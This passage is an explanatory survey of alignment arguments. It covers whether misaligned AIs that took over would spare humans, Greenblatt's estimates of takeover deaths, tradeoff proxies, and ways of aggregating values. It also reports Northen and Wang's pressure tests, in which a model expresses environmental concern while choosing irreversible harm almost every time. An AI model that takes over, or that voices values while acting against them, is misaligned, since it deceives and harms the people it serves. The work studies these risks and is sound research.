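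Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their short answer to the question *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* is "Not in the way that matters." They warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice and will give people a decent share of its resources, because many different motives could produce the same behaviour. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, they add that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, which suggests that an AI with a slightly human-like preference could satisfy it with something other than humans.

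A small amount of general generosity wouldn't do much for people unless it was directed at them in particular. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the billionaire Arnault. If Arnault gave $77 to one thing after another at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend money on.

Christiano replies that ordinary kindness isn't so hard to get right. If people tried to help an alien species and the aliens hated the proposed help, most people would try something else. They wouldn't need a complete theory of what the aliens would want after ideal reflection. This is a good answer to the claim that caring about someone requires great philosophical precision. It helps less if the AI cares about something other than existing people, because then it has no reason to ask them what they want.

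The origins of human kindness may matter too. *Niceness is unnatural* observes that people can often tell who really cares about them, and that those who only pretend to care do less well. If an AI's kindness depended on similar pressures, it might not develop where nobody could detect the pretence. Christiano gives some weight to another difference: evolution made humans kind before they became very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become cleverer. If kindness were a serious liability in that training, enough training would eventually remove it.

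Neither side can measure the probability they disagree about. Soares's examples show that many forms of slight caring wouldn't save anyone, but you could be nearly certain that people would die only if almost all forms would fail to save them. Soares wasn't sure whether his confidence went above 90 per cent. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might preserve existing people and change them into something it preferred.

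### An attempt at numbers

Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and works.

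A small motive to save people could fail in several ways. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a large loss. Or it might never get round to saving people, just as human organisations are bad at doing small tasks unrelated to their main work. Several AIs might also be racing one another. If they all waited a few days, they would lose almost nothing as a group, but an AI that waited while its rivals didn't could lose a large share of everything.

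Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial expansion would cause human extinction at about 15 per cent. He also adds deaths from the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AIs win, and deaths caused by AIs that actively want to harm people. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the figures are best read as a summary of his judgement. A reader who commented on the notes accepted much of the reasoning but put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

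### Survival, freedom and the rest of the universe

These estimates cover only whether people would survive, not whether the survivors could live as they chose or what would happen to the rest of the universe.

An AI that optimised only for human survival would try to keep people alive using as few resources as possible. Greenblatt suggests that it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of the available resources, or less. Preserving Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. A term for survival would not protect the oceans or the cathedral.

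The kindness Christiano describes would protect much more, because an AI that cared about what people wanted would have some reason to leave them their oceans and cathedrals. This indirect representation could cover values that nobody had thought to give the AI, as long as people could pursue them with the very small share of resources it allowed them.

The budget might still exclude nearly everything beyond Earth. The same commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each living person it kills. It gains 10 units from a star that people use as they like, and 1,000 from a star that it uses itself. It would lose 8 billion units by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star just so that they could use it, because it would lose 990 units.

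If you mainly want your family to live, this AI is vastly better than one that kills everyone. But if you hold a view that Moorhouse and MacAskill call fussy, the two outcomes may be almost equally bad, because in both, people lose nearly all of what the universe could have offered. Some of the disagreement between Soares and his critics comes from this difference. Soares says he mostly cares about making the future of the physical universe wonderful, and hasn't thought much about whether a few people might survive on a spare asteroid. His critics reply that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed, so anyone who tells them this will almost certainly happen needs good evidence.

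### A term for everything, at the wrong exchange rates

Giving a value a tiny weight is one way an AI can misjudge how much that value matters. Cross and colleagues ask how badly tradeoff proxies in general could turn out.

In this model, which keeps the attributes of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, true utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. The AI maximises its own function V, which is also continuous and rises with every attribute, but V may trade the attributes off at completely different rates. A state is on the frontier if getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. The frontier includes states that the world can get arbitrarily close to but never reach.

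Cross and colleagues call V η-catastrophic if, as the AI's power to optimise grows without limit, expected true utility ends up no higher than η. This must happen wherever the AI starts and whatever method it uses. Here η is any number from the lowest true utility that is possible up to, but not including, the highest. Their Theorem 6.1 applies when no attribute can grow or fall without limit:

- An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

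One direction of the proof is simple. For any state off the frontier, some other state has more of one attribute and no less of the rest. V rises with every attribute, so that other state has a higher V, and the AI therefore ends up on the frontier. If every state there is worth more than η, no tradeoff proxy can be η-catastrophic.

For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take any state on the frontier and construct a V that has its highest value there and nowhere else. If the states are points on a map, with contour lines joining points of equal V, they draw a contour that touches the feasible region only at the chosen state. This is possible because any state with more of one attribute and no less of the others is infeasible, which leaves a gap for the contour to run through. If the chosen state is worth η or less, an AI that maximises this V causes the damage.

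Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant, buying the ingredients and cooking. Its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate information about both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals.

Cross and colleagues draw the possible combinations as a region with a curved edge. A quarter circle gives a numerical example. Let m be the number of meals in hundreds and s be satisfaction. Neither can be negative, and m² + s² can be at most 100. Suppose the owner values m + s, but the AI maximises m + s³/1000. Both formulas increase whenever meals or satisfaction increase.

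| Satisfaction | Meals (hundreds) | Value to the owner | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 7.42 |
| 5.00 | 8.66 | 13.66 | 8.79 |
| 1.00 | 9.95 | 10.95 | 9.95 |
| 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The AI serves a thousand meals that nobody enjoys. It would prefer more satisfied customers if that didn't mean serving fewer meals, but raising satisfaction from 0 to 1 would add only 0.001 to its score, while the lost meals would subtract 0.05. Satisfaction falls to its minimum even though the AI's objective includes a term for it, so a value can be eliminated even when premise 1 is false.

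The theorem also implies a limit on the damage. The lowest value on this frontier is 10, at either end, so fully optimising a tradeoff proxy can't leave the owner with less than 10. It couldn't produce an empty restaurant with miserable customers, for example, because that state isn't on the frontier.

A tradeoff proxy can bring about the very worst state only if the region of possible states has an unusual shape. The region must contain a state where any gain in one attribute requires a loss in another, and any loss requires a gain. Cross and colleagues draw a tilted rhombus with two such corners, and admit that shapes like this aren't very natural. Regions that rule out even partial catastrophes are equally unnatural. The restaurant would have such a region if it could serve the most meals and completely satisfy its customers at the same time, since the frontier would then be a single point.

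Less extreme errors may do much less harm. Cross and colleagues mention people who value 2a + b and an AI that values a + 2b. On a quarter circle like the restaurant's, the AI's choice gives people 17.9 units when they could have had 22.4, a loss of a fifth. If the edge is a straight line, a + b = 10, the AI puts everything into b and people get 10 units when they could have had 20. A straight edge leads to all-or-nothing choices for the same reason that linear returns do.

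### Possible and probable

Cross and colleagues note that the theorem shows that bad tradeoff proxies exist, not that they are likely. Finding that probability would require knowing how often training produces each possible V. They suggest giving simpler functions a higher probability, since there is some evidence that trained systems favour them. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and by choosing a suitable language you can make a given function's probability as high or as low as you like.

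The same caveat applies to another of their results, which uses a test that looks much stricter. Suppose developers can keep the AI's value function within any margin they choose of the human one, except in a proportion of states that they can make as small as they like but not zero. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can still pass. Among other changes to the human function, they add a thin spike at the worst possible state, so that the AI values this state most. They acknowledge that such a function isn't particularly natural.

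Their railway example shows how little an AI's values need to differ from people's for it to choose a crash. The AI controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. The AI agrees about the first three but gives the last a value of 1, so it chooses the crash even though it is wrong about only one setting in four. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one mistake among them could still be enough to cause a crash.

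The restaurant AI would also have failed a check on its exchange rates. When satisfaction is close to zero, it treats extra satisfaction as almost worthless compared with extra meals, although the owner values them equally. If developers could guarantee that the AI's exchange rate was always between half and twice the owner's, it would have to stop on the part of the curve where neither satisfaction nor meals in hundreds is more than twice the other. The worst result there is about 8.9 hundred meals with a satisfaction of 4.5, worth 13.4 to the owner, only about 5 per cent below the best possible.

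## Values outside the range the AI respects

Human values conflict, so no AI can satisfy all of them in full. Its builders might settle for a range of common, generally accepted values and weight those sensibly. Commenters on *Why the AI alignment problem might be unsolvable*, a short story on the online forum LessWrong, argue at length about what would then happen to values outside that range.

Two characters in the story conclude that nobody can align a superintelligence with human values. They reason that people's ordinary wants conflict, and that even morality comes in four competing kinds: an eye for an eye, the golden rule, maximising flourishing and minimising suffering. In Sailor Vulcan's *A Tale of Four Moralities*, a children's story about stolen teddy bears, four children each act on a different one of these moralities.

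A critic replied that nobody had expected an AI to agree with everyone about everything. The critic thought it might still be possible to build a superintelligence with values inside the normal range of generally respected ones, and that this would be pretty good. The story's author answered that such an AI would eliminate every value outside that range, because it would have no reason to spare resources for anything its objective left out.

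### A pastime the AI doesn't care for

The author's example was reading adult fan fiction about *My Little Pony*, a children's cartoon. Few people value this pastime and many would mock it, but the author thought it self-evident that removing an unpopular value doesn't always make the world better.

The critic agreed that the stories take up atoms, and that an AI with nothing in its values to stop it would use those atoms for something else. But an AI that cared about people getting what they want would leave the stories alone even if it wasn't fond of them, because some people want to write or read them.

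This is indirect representation, in which the AI's utility function covers a value without having a term for it. Premise 1 is still true of fan fiction, because the function has no term for it and would be the same if nobody had ever written any. Premise 4 is false, because readers want the stories and that gives the AI a reason to keep them. It was a mistake to infer from the missing term that the AI had no such reason.

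Indirect representation would also have saved the cathedral. If the AI had counted everything the townspeople wanted from the building, including its beauty, the cathedral would have scored 15 against the clinic's 12.

The support still has to outweigh what the same resources could do for other people. Suppose the server that holds the stories uses energy that could give other people 3 units of satisfaction a year, and each reader gets 1 unit a year from the stories. The AI keeps the server running for 500 readers and switches it off when only two are left. The critic accepted that an AI might sometimes reuse the atoms for something it valued vastly more, but pointed out that people already lose such things, for example when a server ends up in a war zone or its owner has to sell it to pay medical bills.

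The critic also complained that "eliminating a value" could mean either that nobody holds the value any more, or that people still hold it but the world no longer gives them what they want. The general argument uses the second meaning, since it concerns how much of a thing the world contains. But the two are connected, because indirect representation lasts only as long as somebody wants the thing.

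### An admirable person in charge

To make the disagreement more concrete, the critic suggested imagining someone whose values you admire in charge of the world. This person would be far more intelligent and knowledgeable than before, have no mental defects that would cause bad mistakes, and somehow avoid the selfishness that power often brings. The critic wouldn't fully trust any human with this job, but wouldn't expect such a ruler to eliminate people with different values or make everyone live by the ruler's own.

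The critic used Barack Obama as an example, though readers could substitute anyone they preferred. Obama doesn't share all of humanity's values, and he presumably doesn't love *My Little Pony* fan fiction, but an all-powerful Obama probably wouldn't feel any need to take it away from people who do. If engineers could copy values like his into an AI, niche pastimes could survive even though the AI held only a small part of the range of human values. The critic thought the real danger was that nobody might work out how to give an AI even roughly human values.

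The author also objected that nobody could program an AI to value human freedom, because such an AI would do nothing most of the time and step in only when something was about to go drastically wrong, which the author thought wouldn't be optimisation at all. But doing nothing is one of an optimiser's options, and a utility function can rank it highest. A different commenter sketched a function that gives 0 to worlds with atrocities and 1 to worlds without them, plus a preference for having little impact. Without that preference, an AI designed only to be certain of preventing atrocities would have a reason to watch everybody all the time, much as the thermostat had a reason to build a mining empire.

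It is also unclear how many moral questions one person's values would settle. Vinding (2018) argues in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that no single brain could contain enough information to resolve every moral dilemma the future will bring. An admirable person may have sound instincts about other people's hobbies but no view on whether a million software copies of one reader should count as a million readers. Somebody would have to guess what that person would say after learning more, and different ways of guessing could give different answers.

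### Ten people and a hundred units

Even an AI that cares about people getting what they want needs a rule for cases where they want the same resources. Suppose it has 100 units of resources to divide among ten people. For nine of them, each unit produces one unit of satisfaction. The tenth wants something rare that takes ten times as much, so each unit produces only a tenth of a unit of satisfaction.

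If the AI maximises total satisfaction and returns are linear, the tenth person gets nothing, because each unit gives anyone else ten times as much satisfaction. If it gives everyone equal shares, he gets 10 units. If it puts the worst-off person first, it must bring everyone to the same satisfaction level, s. The other nine then need 9s units between them and the tenth needs 10s, so 19s = 100 and s is about 5.26. The tenth person therefore gets about 53 of the 100 units.

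| Rule | Units for each of the nine | Units for the tenth | Satisfaction of each of the nine | Satisfaction of the tenth | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 11.1 | 0 | 11.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 91 |
| Worst-off person first | 5.3 | 52.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 52.6 |

In the first row, the AI counts the tenth person's satisfaction the same as everyone else's, yet what he wants still falls to its minimum. He would also get nothing if satisfying him took only 1 per cent more resources than satisfying anyone else. An AI can therefore eliminate a value even if it represents that value indirectly and shows no prejudice against the people who hold it.

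He does better if satisfaction has diminishing returns. If satisfaction is the square root of what it was in the linear case, maximising the total gives him about 1.1 units. If it is the logarithm of that value, he gets 10 units, the same as under equal shares. His satisfaction from y units is then ln(y/10), which equals ln y − ln 10. The AI can't change the ln 10 term, so at the margin it has as much reason to give resources to him as to anyone else.

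*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the approach of having an AI satisfy the sum of people's preferences, partly because it gives people reasons to misreport what they want. Under the worst-off rule, an ordinary person who convinced the AI that he was ten times as hard to satisfy would get 52.6 units and enjoy all of them. Under the largest-total rule, he should claim to get twice as much satisfaction from each unit as anyone else, because the AI would then give him everything. A superintelligence might catch most liars, but it would have more trouble with someone who had sincerely acquired a taste that takes many units to satisfy.

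One of the forum's commenters suggested that, instead of adding utility functions together, the AI could use each one to classify every possible action as acceptable or unacceptable, then pick at random from the actions acceptable under all of them. This would give the tenth person a veto over any plan that left him with nothing. But the other nine would also have vetoes, and there might be no plan that everyone approved. The scheme would protect people from bad changes much more reliably than it would get them anything they didn't already have.

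### Working out what people want

An AI that cares about people's wants has to find out what they are, and this may be hardest for wants that other people disapprove of. Many systems infer preferences from choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]).

E[U(c)] is the expected utility of choice c to that person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the ratio of their probabilities is the exponential of β times the difference in expected utility.

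Suppose β is 1, and a reader at home alone picks fan fiction over a respectable novel on nine evenings out of ten. The AI infers that fan fiction is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her. On the train, where other people can see her screen, she picks it only one time in ten, and an AI that saw only these journeys would infer that she preferred the novel by the same 2.2 units. It could correct for her embarrassment if it knew about it. But choices alone can't show which explanation is right, according to research that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. The same behaviour could even come from someone who consistently acts against her own preferences, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule this out.

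Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences aren't the most basic thing for an AI to look for. If the reader likes the stories because she made her friends through them, an AI that knew only how often she opened the file might replace the stories with something just as absorbing and leave her lonelier.

### Wishes about how other people live

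People also have wishes about how others live. Suppose the reader gets 5 units of satisfaction from her stories, and 100 neighbours would each get 0.1 units from knowing that nobody read such things. An AI that added up every wish would count 10 units for a ban and 5 against, so it would ban the stories. Wishes like the neighbours' are common. The critic on the forum pointed out that some people regard sexual continence and honour as moral matters, though the story's author had dismissed them as social customs.

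The AI could ignore all wishes about other people's lives. That would protect the reader, but it would leave out much of what many people consider morality, including the wish for strangers to be free. It would also leave out a mother's wish for her adult children to be happy.

A more promising approach is to ask the neighbours what the rule should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse people's judgements about a particular norm with their preferences all things considered. A neighbour can find the stories distasteful and still think that people should be free to read them. A majority might therefore favour leaving the reader alone. If it didn't, her pastime would depend on whether the AI gave freedom enough weight to overrule the majority.

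A commenter on the forum proposed enclaves where each group could pursue its own values. This works for people who mainly want to live in a certain way among others who do the same, but it can't satisfy someone who wants nobody anywhere to read fan fiction.

### Values that nobody is left to hold

Indirect representation protects a valley if somebody wants it to stay wild, and the songs of a people who have died out if somebody alive wants to hear them. If nobody wants these things, the AI has no more reason to keep them than it would if it didn't care what humans want.

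If an AI builds on a wilderness after the last person who wanted it dies, whether this is a loss depends on why the wilderness mattered. If it mattered only because people wanted it, nothing of value is lost. But some people think a wilderness matters in itself, and they want it to survive them. An AI that stopped protecting it when they died would have satisfied them while they lived but ignored what they asked for.

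Engineers could tell the AI to count the wishes of the dead, but they would then have to decide which wishes still counted and for how long. The dead greatly outnumber the living, and many had strong views about how later generations should live. Counting all their wishes equally might save the valley and the songs, but it could also bring back many bans.

### Cheaper wants and easier people

An AI can close the gap between what people want and what they have by changing what they want. In the ten-person example, the worst-off rule gave the tenth person more than half of all the resources. Suppose the AI could spend 20 units on altering him so that he wanted the same things as everyone else. It could then give each of the ten people 8 of the remaining 80 units, and by its measure everyone would be better off, at 8 instead of 5.26. Everyone would still be better off by that measure if the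 alteration took any amount below about 47 units.

The rule that favours him most therefore gives the AI the strongest reason to change him. If the AI maximised the total with linear returns, it would gain nothing by changing him, because the other nine could already use every unit just as well. It would also gain nothing under equal shares, because he would get 10 units whatever he wanted.

His rare taste would disappear without anyone dying or going unsatisfied. An AI could prevent this by judging every outcome by the wants people have today, but people change their minds for good reasons, and someone who has grown to love mountains shouldn't have to live for ever by the wishes he had at twelve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it is unclear what it means to align an AI with a person whose preferences change or conflict. The AI would need to distinguish influences that people would accept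 from ones that merely make them easier to please, which it can't do by counting satisfied wants.

It might be simpler for the AI to create new people. Suppose it can make beings that get 20 units of satisfaction from each unit of resources. If it maximises total satisfaction, it gives all 100 units of resources to these beings and none to the original ten people. This resembles Soares's worry that an AI would rather run beings it prefers than leave existing people their sunlight, except that here the AI cares about satisfaction in general.

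Equal shares don't help much if the AI, or anyone else, can add people freely. If ten people share 100 units equally, ninety newcomers would cut each person's share from 10 units to 1. The worst-off rule gives the AI no reason to add people who would use up resources, but it does give a reason to prevent the birth of anyone hard to satisfy. Without the tenth person, the other nine could have had 11.1 units each. If the AI counted only people who already exist, it would have no direct reason to care about a child born tomorrow.

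### Values that people exclude on purpose

Some values are outside the respected range because they harm people. The critic on the forum mentioned some psychopaths and violent religious zealots. Their values are human, but society tries to give these people as little influence as possible. Most people would be glad if an AI eliminated the desire to torture, or at least left it permanently unsatisfied.

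Respected values are not always harmless, and harmless values are not always respected. Fan fiction is harmless but widely mocked, while revenge has been respectable in many societies. A builder who gave the AI only respected values would exclude fan fiction and might include revenge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are morally acceptable. It describes how to pursue any set of preferences consistently.

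An AI could instead exclude only values that harm others, but someone would still have to define harm. The neighbours who dislike fan fiction may sincerely say that living among people who read it harms them. If the AI accepts this, the harm rule protects the fan fiction reader no more than the respect rule did. The reader is safe if the AI counts only more tangible harms, such as injury, theft or coercion, but it would then be applying a particular view of liberty that some of the people it served would reject.

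### Humans as paperclip maximisers

The case of the admirable ruler assumes that someone whose values look good in ordinary life would still look good with unlimited power. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Scott Alexander, 2018) casts doubt on this by arguing that moral systems that agree about familiar cases can disagree completely about what would be best. Alexander compares this to arm strength and grip strength, which are strongly correlated even though the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip.

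Carlsmith quotes Alexander's comparison of moral systems to the railway lines around San Francisco. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, Alexander suggests, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, religion would have everyone singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and strict moral rules would make everyone a libertarian.

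Carlsmith worries that value fragility may apply between humans as well as between humans and AIs. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but that nothing similar corrects its values. Soares expects early AIs to have messy, tangled motives, so what they end up wanting will depend on how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds are tangled too, and that reality doesn't correct our values either. He imagines the people who want to fill the universe with bliss splitting into factions over slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure. If a small change to the definition of happiness destroys nearly all its value, each faction would see the others' universes as almost worthless.

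Carlsmith follows this line of thought to an absurd end. If every small difference in values is ruinous, you can trust nobody else with the future, and you can't trust your future self either, because reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith says that this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and that several of its assumptions are open to question. If people's values can differ without being worthless to one another, then anyone who argues from fragility needs to explain why an AI's differences would be so much worse. There may be a good explanation, since an AI might differ from us far more than we differ from one another.

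This also changes the comparison with the admirable ruler. Someone might leave fan fiction alone as president, but if that person turned their values into a single function and rearranged galaxies to maximise it, they might use the readers' atoms for something the function ranks higher. The critic's ruler is reassuring only if "admirable" includes a settled reluctance to maximise in this way.

### Leaving other people's things alone

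Carlsmith observes that people have never relied on having identical values to live together. They manage it partly because they share some norms and partly because nobody has enough power to impose their ideal universe on everyone else. On this view, the danger comes from the imbalance of power as well as from the AI's values.

He doesn't think dividing power is enough. A world shared among staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers has no dictator, but all the humans in it may be dead. He says agents with good values need at least enough power to protect those values. They don't need to control everything, and they needn't treat agents with other values as a paperclip maximiser would treat us.

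A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that people conclude too much from differences in values. If every additional agent with different values made your life worse, ordinary population growth would be bad for you, because each new person reduces your share of power. Yet the reader doubted that someone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, and applied the same reasoning to a world with 80 billion agents of human ability, nine tenths of them AIs. This is a fair reply to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves, but it assumes that the newcomers trade and live peacefully. The reader conceded that the outcome could be very bad if the AIs were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans.

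Carlsmith's next essay in the series, *Being Nicer than Clippy*, develops the ethical side of this. Clippy is a nickname for a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith argues that decent people not only promote what they value but also respect the boundaries around other people's bodies, property and choices, and cooperate with people whose goals they don't share. In his view, much of what is wrong with Clippy is that it kills people and takes what belongs to them.

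Boundaries handle several of the hard cases better than any method of adding up satisfied wants. If each of the ten people owns 10 units, the tenth keeps his, however little satisfaction he gets from them. The AI can't alter him without his consent, and it can't take his share for newcomers who would enjoy it more. Neighbours who dislike what someone reads at home have no say in it, and the AI can respect that limit without knowing how much the reader loves her stories.

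But boundaries protect only those who have them. An unowned wilderness has none, and a child born into a world where others already own everything might start with nothing to protect. It is also unclear what should happen if someone mistreats animals on his own land or creates conscious software to make it suffer. Most people would want to interfere, which would mean relying on a view about what matters that goes beyond respect for property.

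Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also look for an arrangement that doesn't require people to share goals. They propose many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and are negotiated by the people affected. An assistant, for example, would follow the standards of a good assistant rather than try to maximise its user's satisfaction or humanity's. This avoids giving a single objective function control of the world. The proposal doesn't cover what a superintelligence that had already gained control would do for people with niche values, and the agreement would still need a way to protect a minority that everyone else was content to outvote.

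### What everyone would want on reflection

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was an early attempt to include everyone. The AI would ignore many of people's present disagreements and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had spent longer growing and talking together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. Yudkowsky also wanted disagreement to stop the AI more easily than agreement could make it act.

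Humanity as a whole is unlikely to share a love of fan fiction. But nearly everyone has some pastime that others find pointless, so people might well agree, on reflection, to leave one another's harmless pastimes alone, which would protect fan fiction. Fan fiction could still disappear if the AI's extrapolation of human values predicted that its readers would lose interest once they were wiser, though today's readers might reasonably ask why that should count against them.

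The story's author argued that the four moralities could never agree. Someone who cared only about minimising suffering would end the human species if there were a quick and painless way to do it, while someone who cared only about flourishing would not. The person who cared about flourishing would accept one human being's eternal torture if it gave everyone else a wonderful future, but the other would refuse.

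The critic replied in the same discussion that this shows only that people disagree now. The two sides might share one underlying concern and differ because one had noticed more of the terrible suffering and the other more of the missed opportunities. Someone who believes in an eye for an eye might give up the principle on learning that it made things worse even for victims. The author answered that an AI built to pursue an eye for an eye would drop it only while that was useful, and would later go back to it. That seems right about a maximiser with a fixed goal, but coherent extrapolated volition starts from people, who sometimes really change their minds.

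Nobody knows how far people would change their values on reflection. Another commenter suggested that people's preferences might be too inconsistent for any utility function to capture, or that experience might shape them so much that everyone has a different utility function. The commenter also suggested that evolution might have given everyone the same ultimate preference and that people might differ only in how they pursue it, which would make alignment easy. The critic thought that Yudkowsky's proposal was probably wrong, though not obviously so. If the order in which a person reflected on things changed their conclusions, the AI would also need a reason to choose one order over another, and its choice could decide whose values survived.

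### Trading between moral views

People who never agree about values can still make deals. In a moral trade, each side does something the other's values favour, and both get more of what they care about.

Suppose Earth contains 2 units of resources and the rest of the reachable universe contains 998, and two groups each own half of both. One group wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where it is. The other cares only about preserving Earth's landscapes. At first, the happiness group has 500 units it can use and the landscape group has 1. If the landscape group trades its distant galaxies for the other half of Earth, the happiness group has 998 usable units and the landscape group has 2. Both groups roughly double what they can achieve without changing their values.

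Trade does less for groups that want to use the same resources in different ways. If two groups both want every galaxy, one for art and one for bliss, each may have to accept half. They could do better with something that serves both purposes. If each group considered blissful artistic experiences 80 per cent as good as its own favourite use, both would rather fill every galaxy with those experiences than fill half with their favourite.

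In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to agree on the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. But they think that even if only some people aim at what is truly best, trade could let them secure a large part of it, as long as power isn't too concentrated.

They also warn about threats. Suppose one group would consider it a loss of 100 units if anyone created a certain amount of suffering, and another group could create that suffering for 1 unit. The second group could demand almost 100 units not to, even if it had no interest in suffering. Once such demands succeed, others have a reason to make them, and the people who care most about preventing terrible things become the easiest to exploit. On views that count bad things separately from good ones, carrying out a few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future.

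Moral trade also leaves out anyone with nothing to offer. Fan fiction readers could buy their server with a tiny share of the world's resources, but only if they already had that share.

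## What trained AI systems do with values their objectives leave out

Today's AI systems don't come with the kind of utility function the argument has assumed so far, one that somebody could in principle search for a term for beauty. Developers first train a language model, an AI system that produces text, to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and then adjust it by rewarding some answers more than others. The resulting model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read its values off them. Neth calls it controversial even to model AI systems as utility maximisers. So premise 1 (the AI's utility function has no term for V) and premise 2 (the AI maximises that function) may both describe real systems badly.

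Experiments can help to settle this, but an AI can damage a value in several ways, and only crowding out supports the central step of the argument. The AI crowds out beauty if it replaces the cathedral with a clinic, because land used for beauty is then used for health. If dust from the building site blocks the sunset, that is a side effect. If a school's test scores rise while its pupils learn nothing, the scores were a flawed measure of learning.

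### What a reward leaves in place

Developers often adjust language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies*, developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. With the usual penalty, the best policy gives each answer a the probability

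p(a) ∝ p₀(a) · exp(score(a)/β),

where p₀(a) is the answer's probability before this stage and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a patient asks a medical question and the answer has to be short. A blunt answer has room for one more useful fact than a kind one, so it scores 1 point higher, and kindness doesn't affect the score. Before this stage of training, the model gave each answer half the time. Afterwards, it gives the kind answer 27 per cent of the time if the penalty weight β is 1, and about once in 22,000 times if β is 0.1. If the two answers had scored the same, the model would still give each half the time, however weak the penalty.

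This is crowding out on a very small scale, with words as the scarce resource. But kindness never quite reaches zero, because the penalty pushes the model to keep resembling the human writing it learned from. The penalty works a little like a term in the objective for everything people habitually do, including things nobody thought to reward. How much it protects those things depends on how hard the developers optimise.

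### Knowing a value and acting on it

Language models can explain why people grieve when a forest burns down, and most will recommend saving a forest. That shows they know about the value, but premise 1 is about whether they pursue it. Northen and Wang (2026) tested this difference in *Beyond the greenwash*. They had noticed that models generally favour the environment in any simple environmental dilemma, so they added pressure.

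The test has six levels. At the first, the model makes an operational decision under neutral instructions. Later levels introduce a performance target, a single metric as the only goal, a threat to decommission the model, and an instruction to ignore side effects. The last level applies the most pressure. Each level has 40 scenarios, 22 of which include both an option that does irreversible harm for a short-term gain and one that is good for everyone. The model must commit to a decision within 16 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

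Northen and Wang first tested an open model from the Qwen3 family. It chose irreversible harm 25 per cent of the time on average across the six levels, with the first and last counting half, although the figure was 64 to 77 per cent in what they call tail scenarios. They then gave it a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told it to talk warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on the business figures. The average rose to 97 per cent. The model could evidently express concern for the environment while choosing the harm almost every time.

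They also trained three versions of the model on a small collection of texts about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI systems together. Its core was 557 documents, including 198 adapted from World Bank project evaluations. The trained versions chose irreversible harm between 0.4 and 8.6 per cent of the time. On a 50-question test of general knowledge, all three got 42 right, the same as the original. The test is small, but the result fits the idea that training can change what a model acts on without much change in what it knows. The system prompt that had corrupted the original model raised the most robust version's rate of choosing irreversible harm only from 0.4 to 6.8 per cent. However, the most heavily trained version gave way most often.

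The "only goal" instruction makes this the closest of these experiments to an omitted value, because it tells the model to disregard everything except one number. Northen and Wang keep the scenarios secret so that nobody can train on them, which means an outsider can't tell whether harming nature frees land or water for the business or is only a by-product. One level tells the model to ignore side effects, which suggests that some of the harm is a by-product. No real forest was at stake, and Northen and Wang work for Bioaligned Labs, which develops this kind of training. In their comparison of 21 current models, the best group gave way so rarely that the test could no longer distinguish a deep disposition from a superficial one.

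### How much there is to tell an AI

A few hundred documents may be enough to make a model act on one neglected value, but Nayebi (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that doing the same for all the others is intractable.

In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents begin with different beliefs and private information. They count as aligned when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by no more than a small ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

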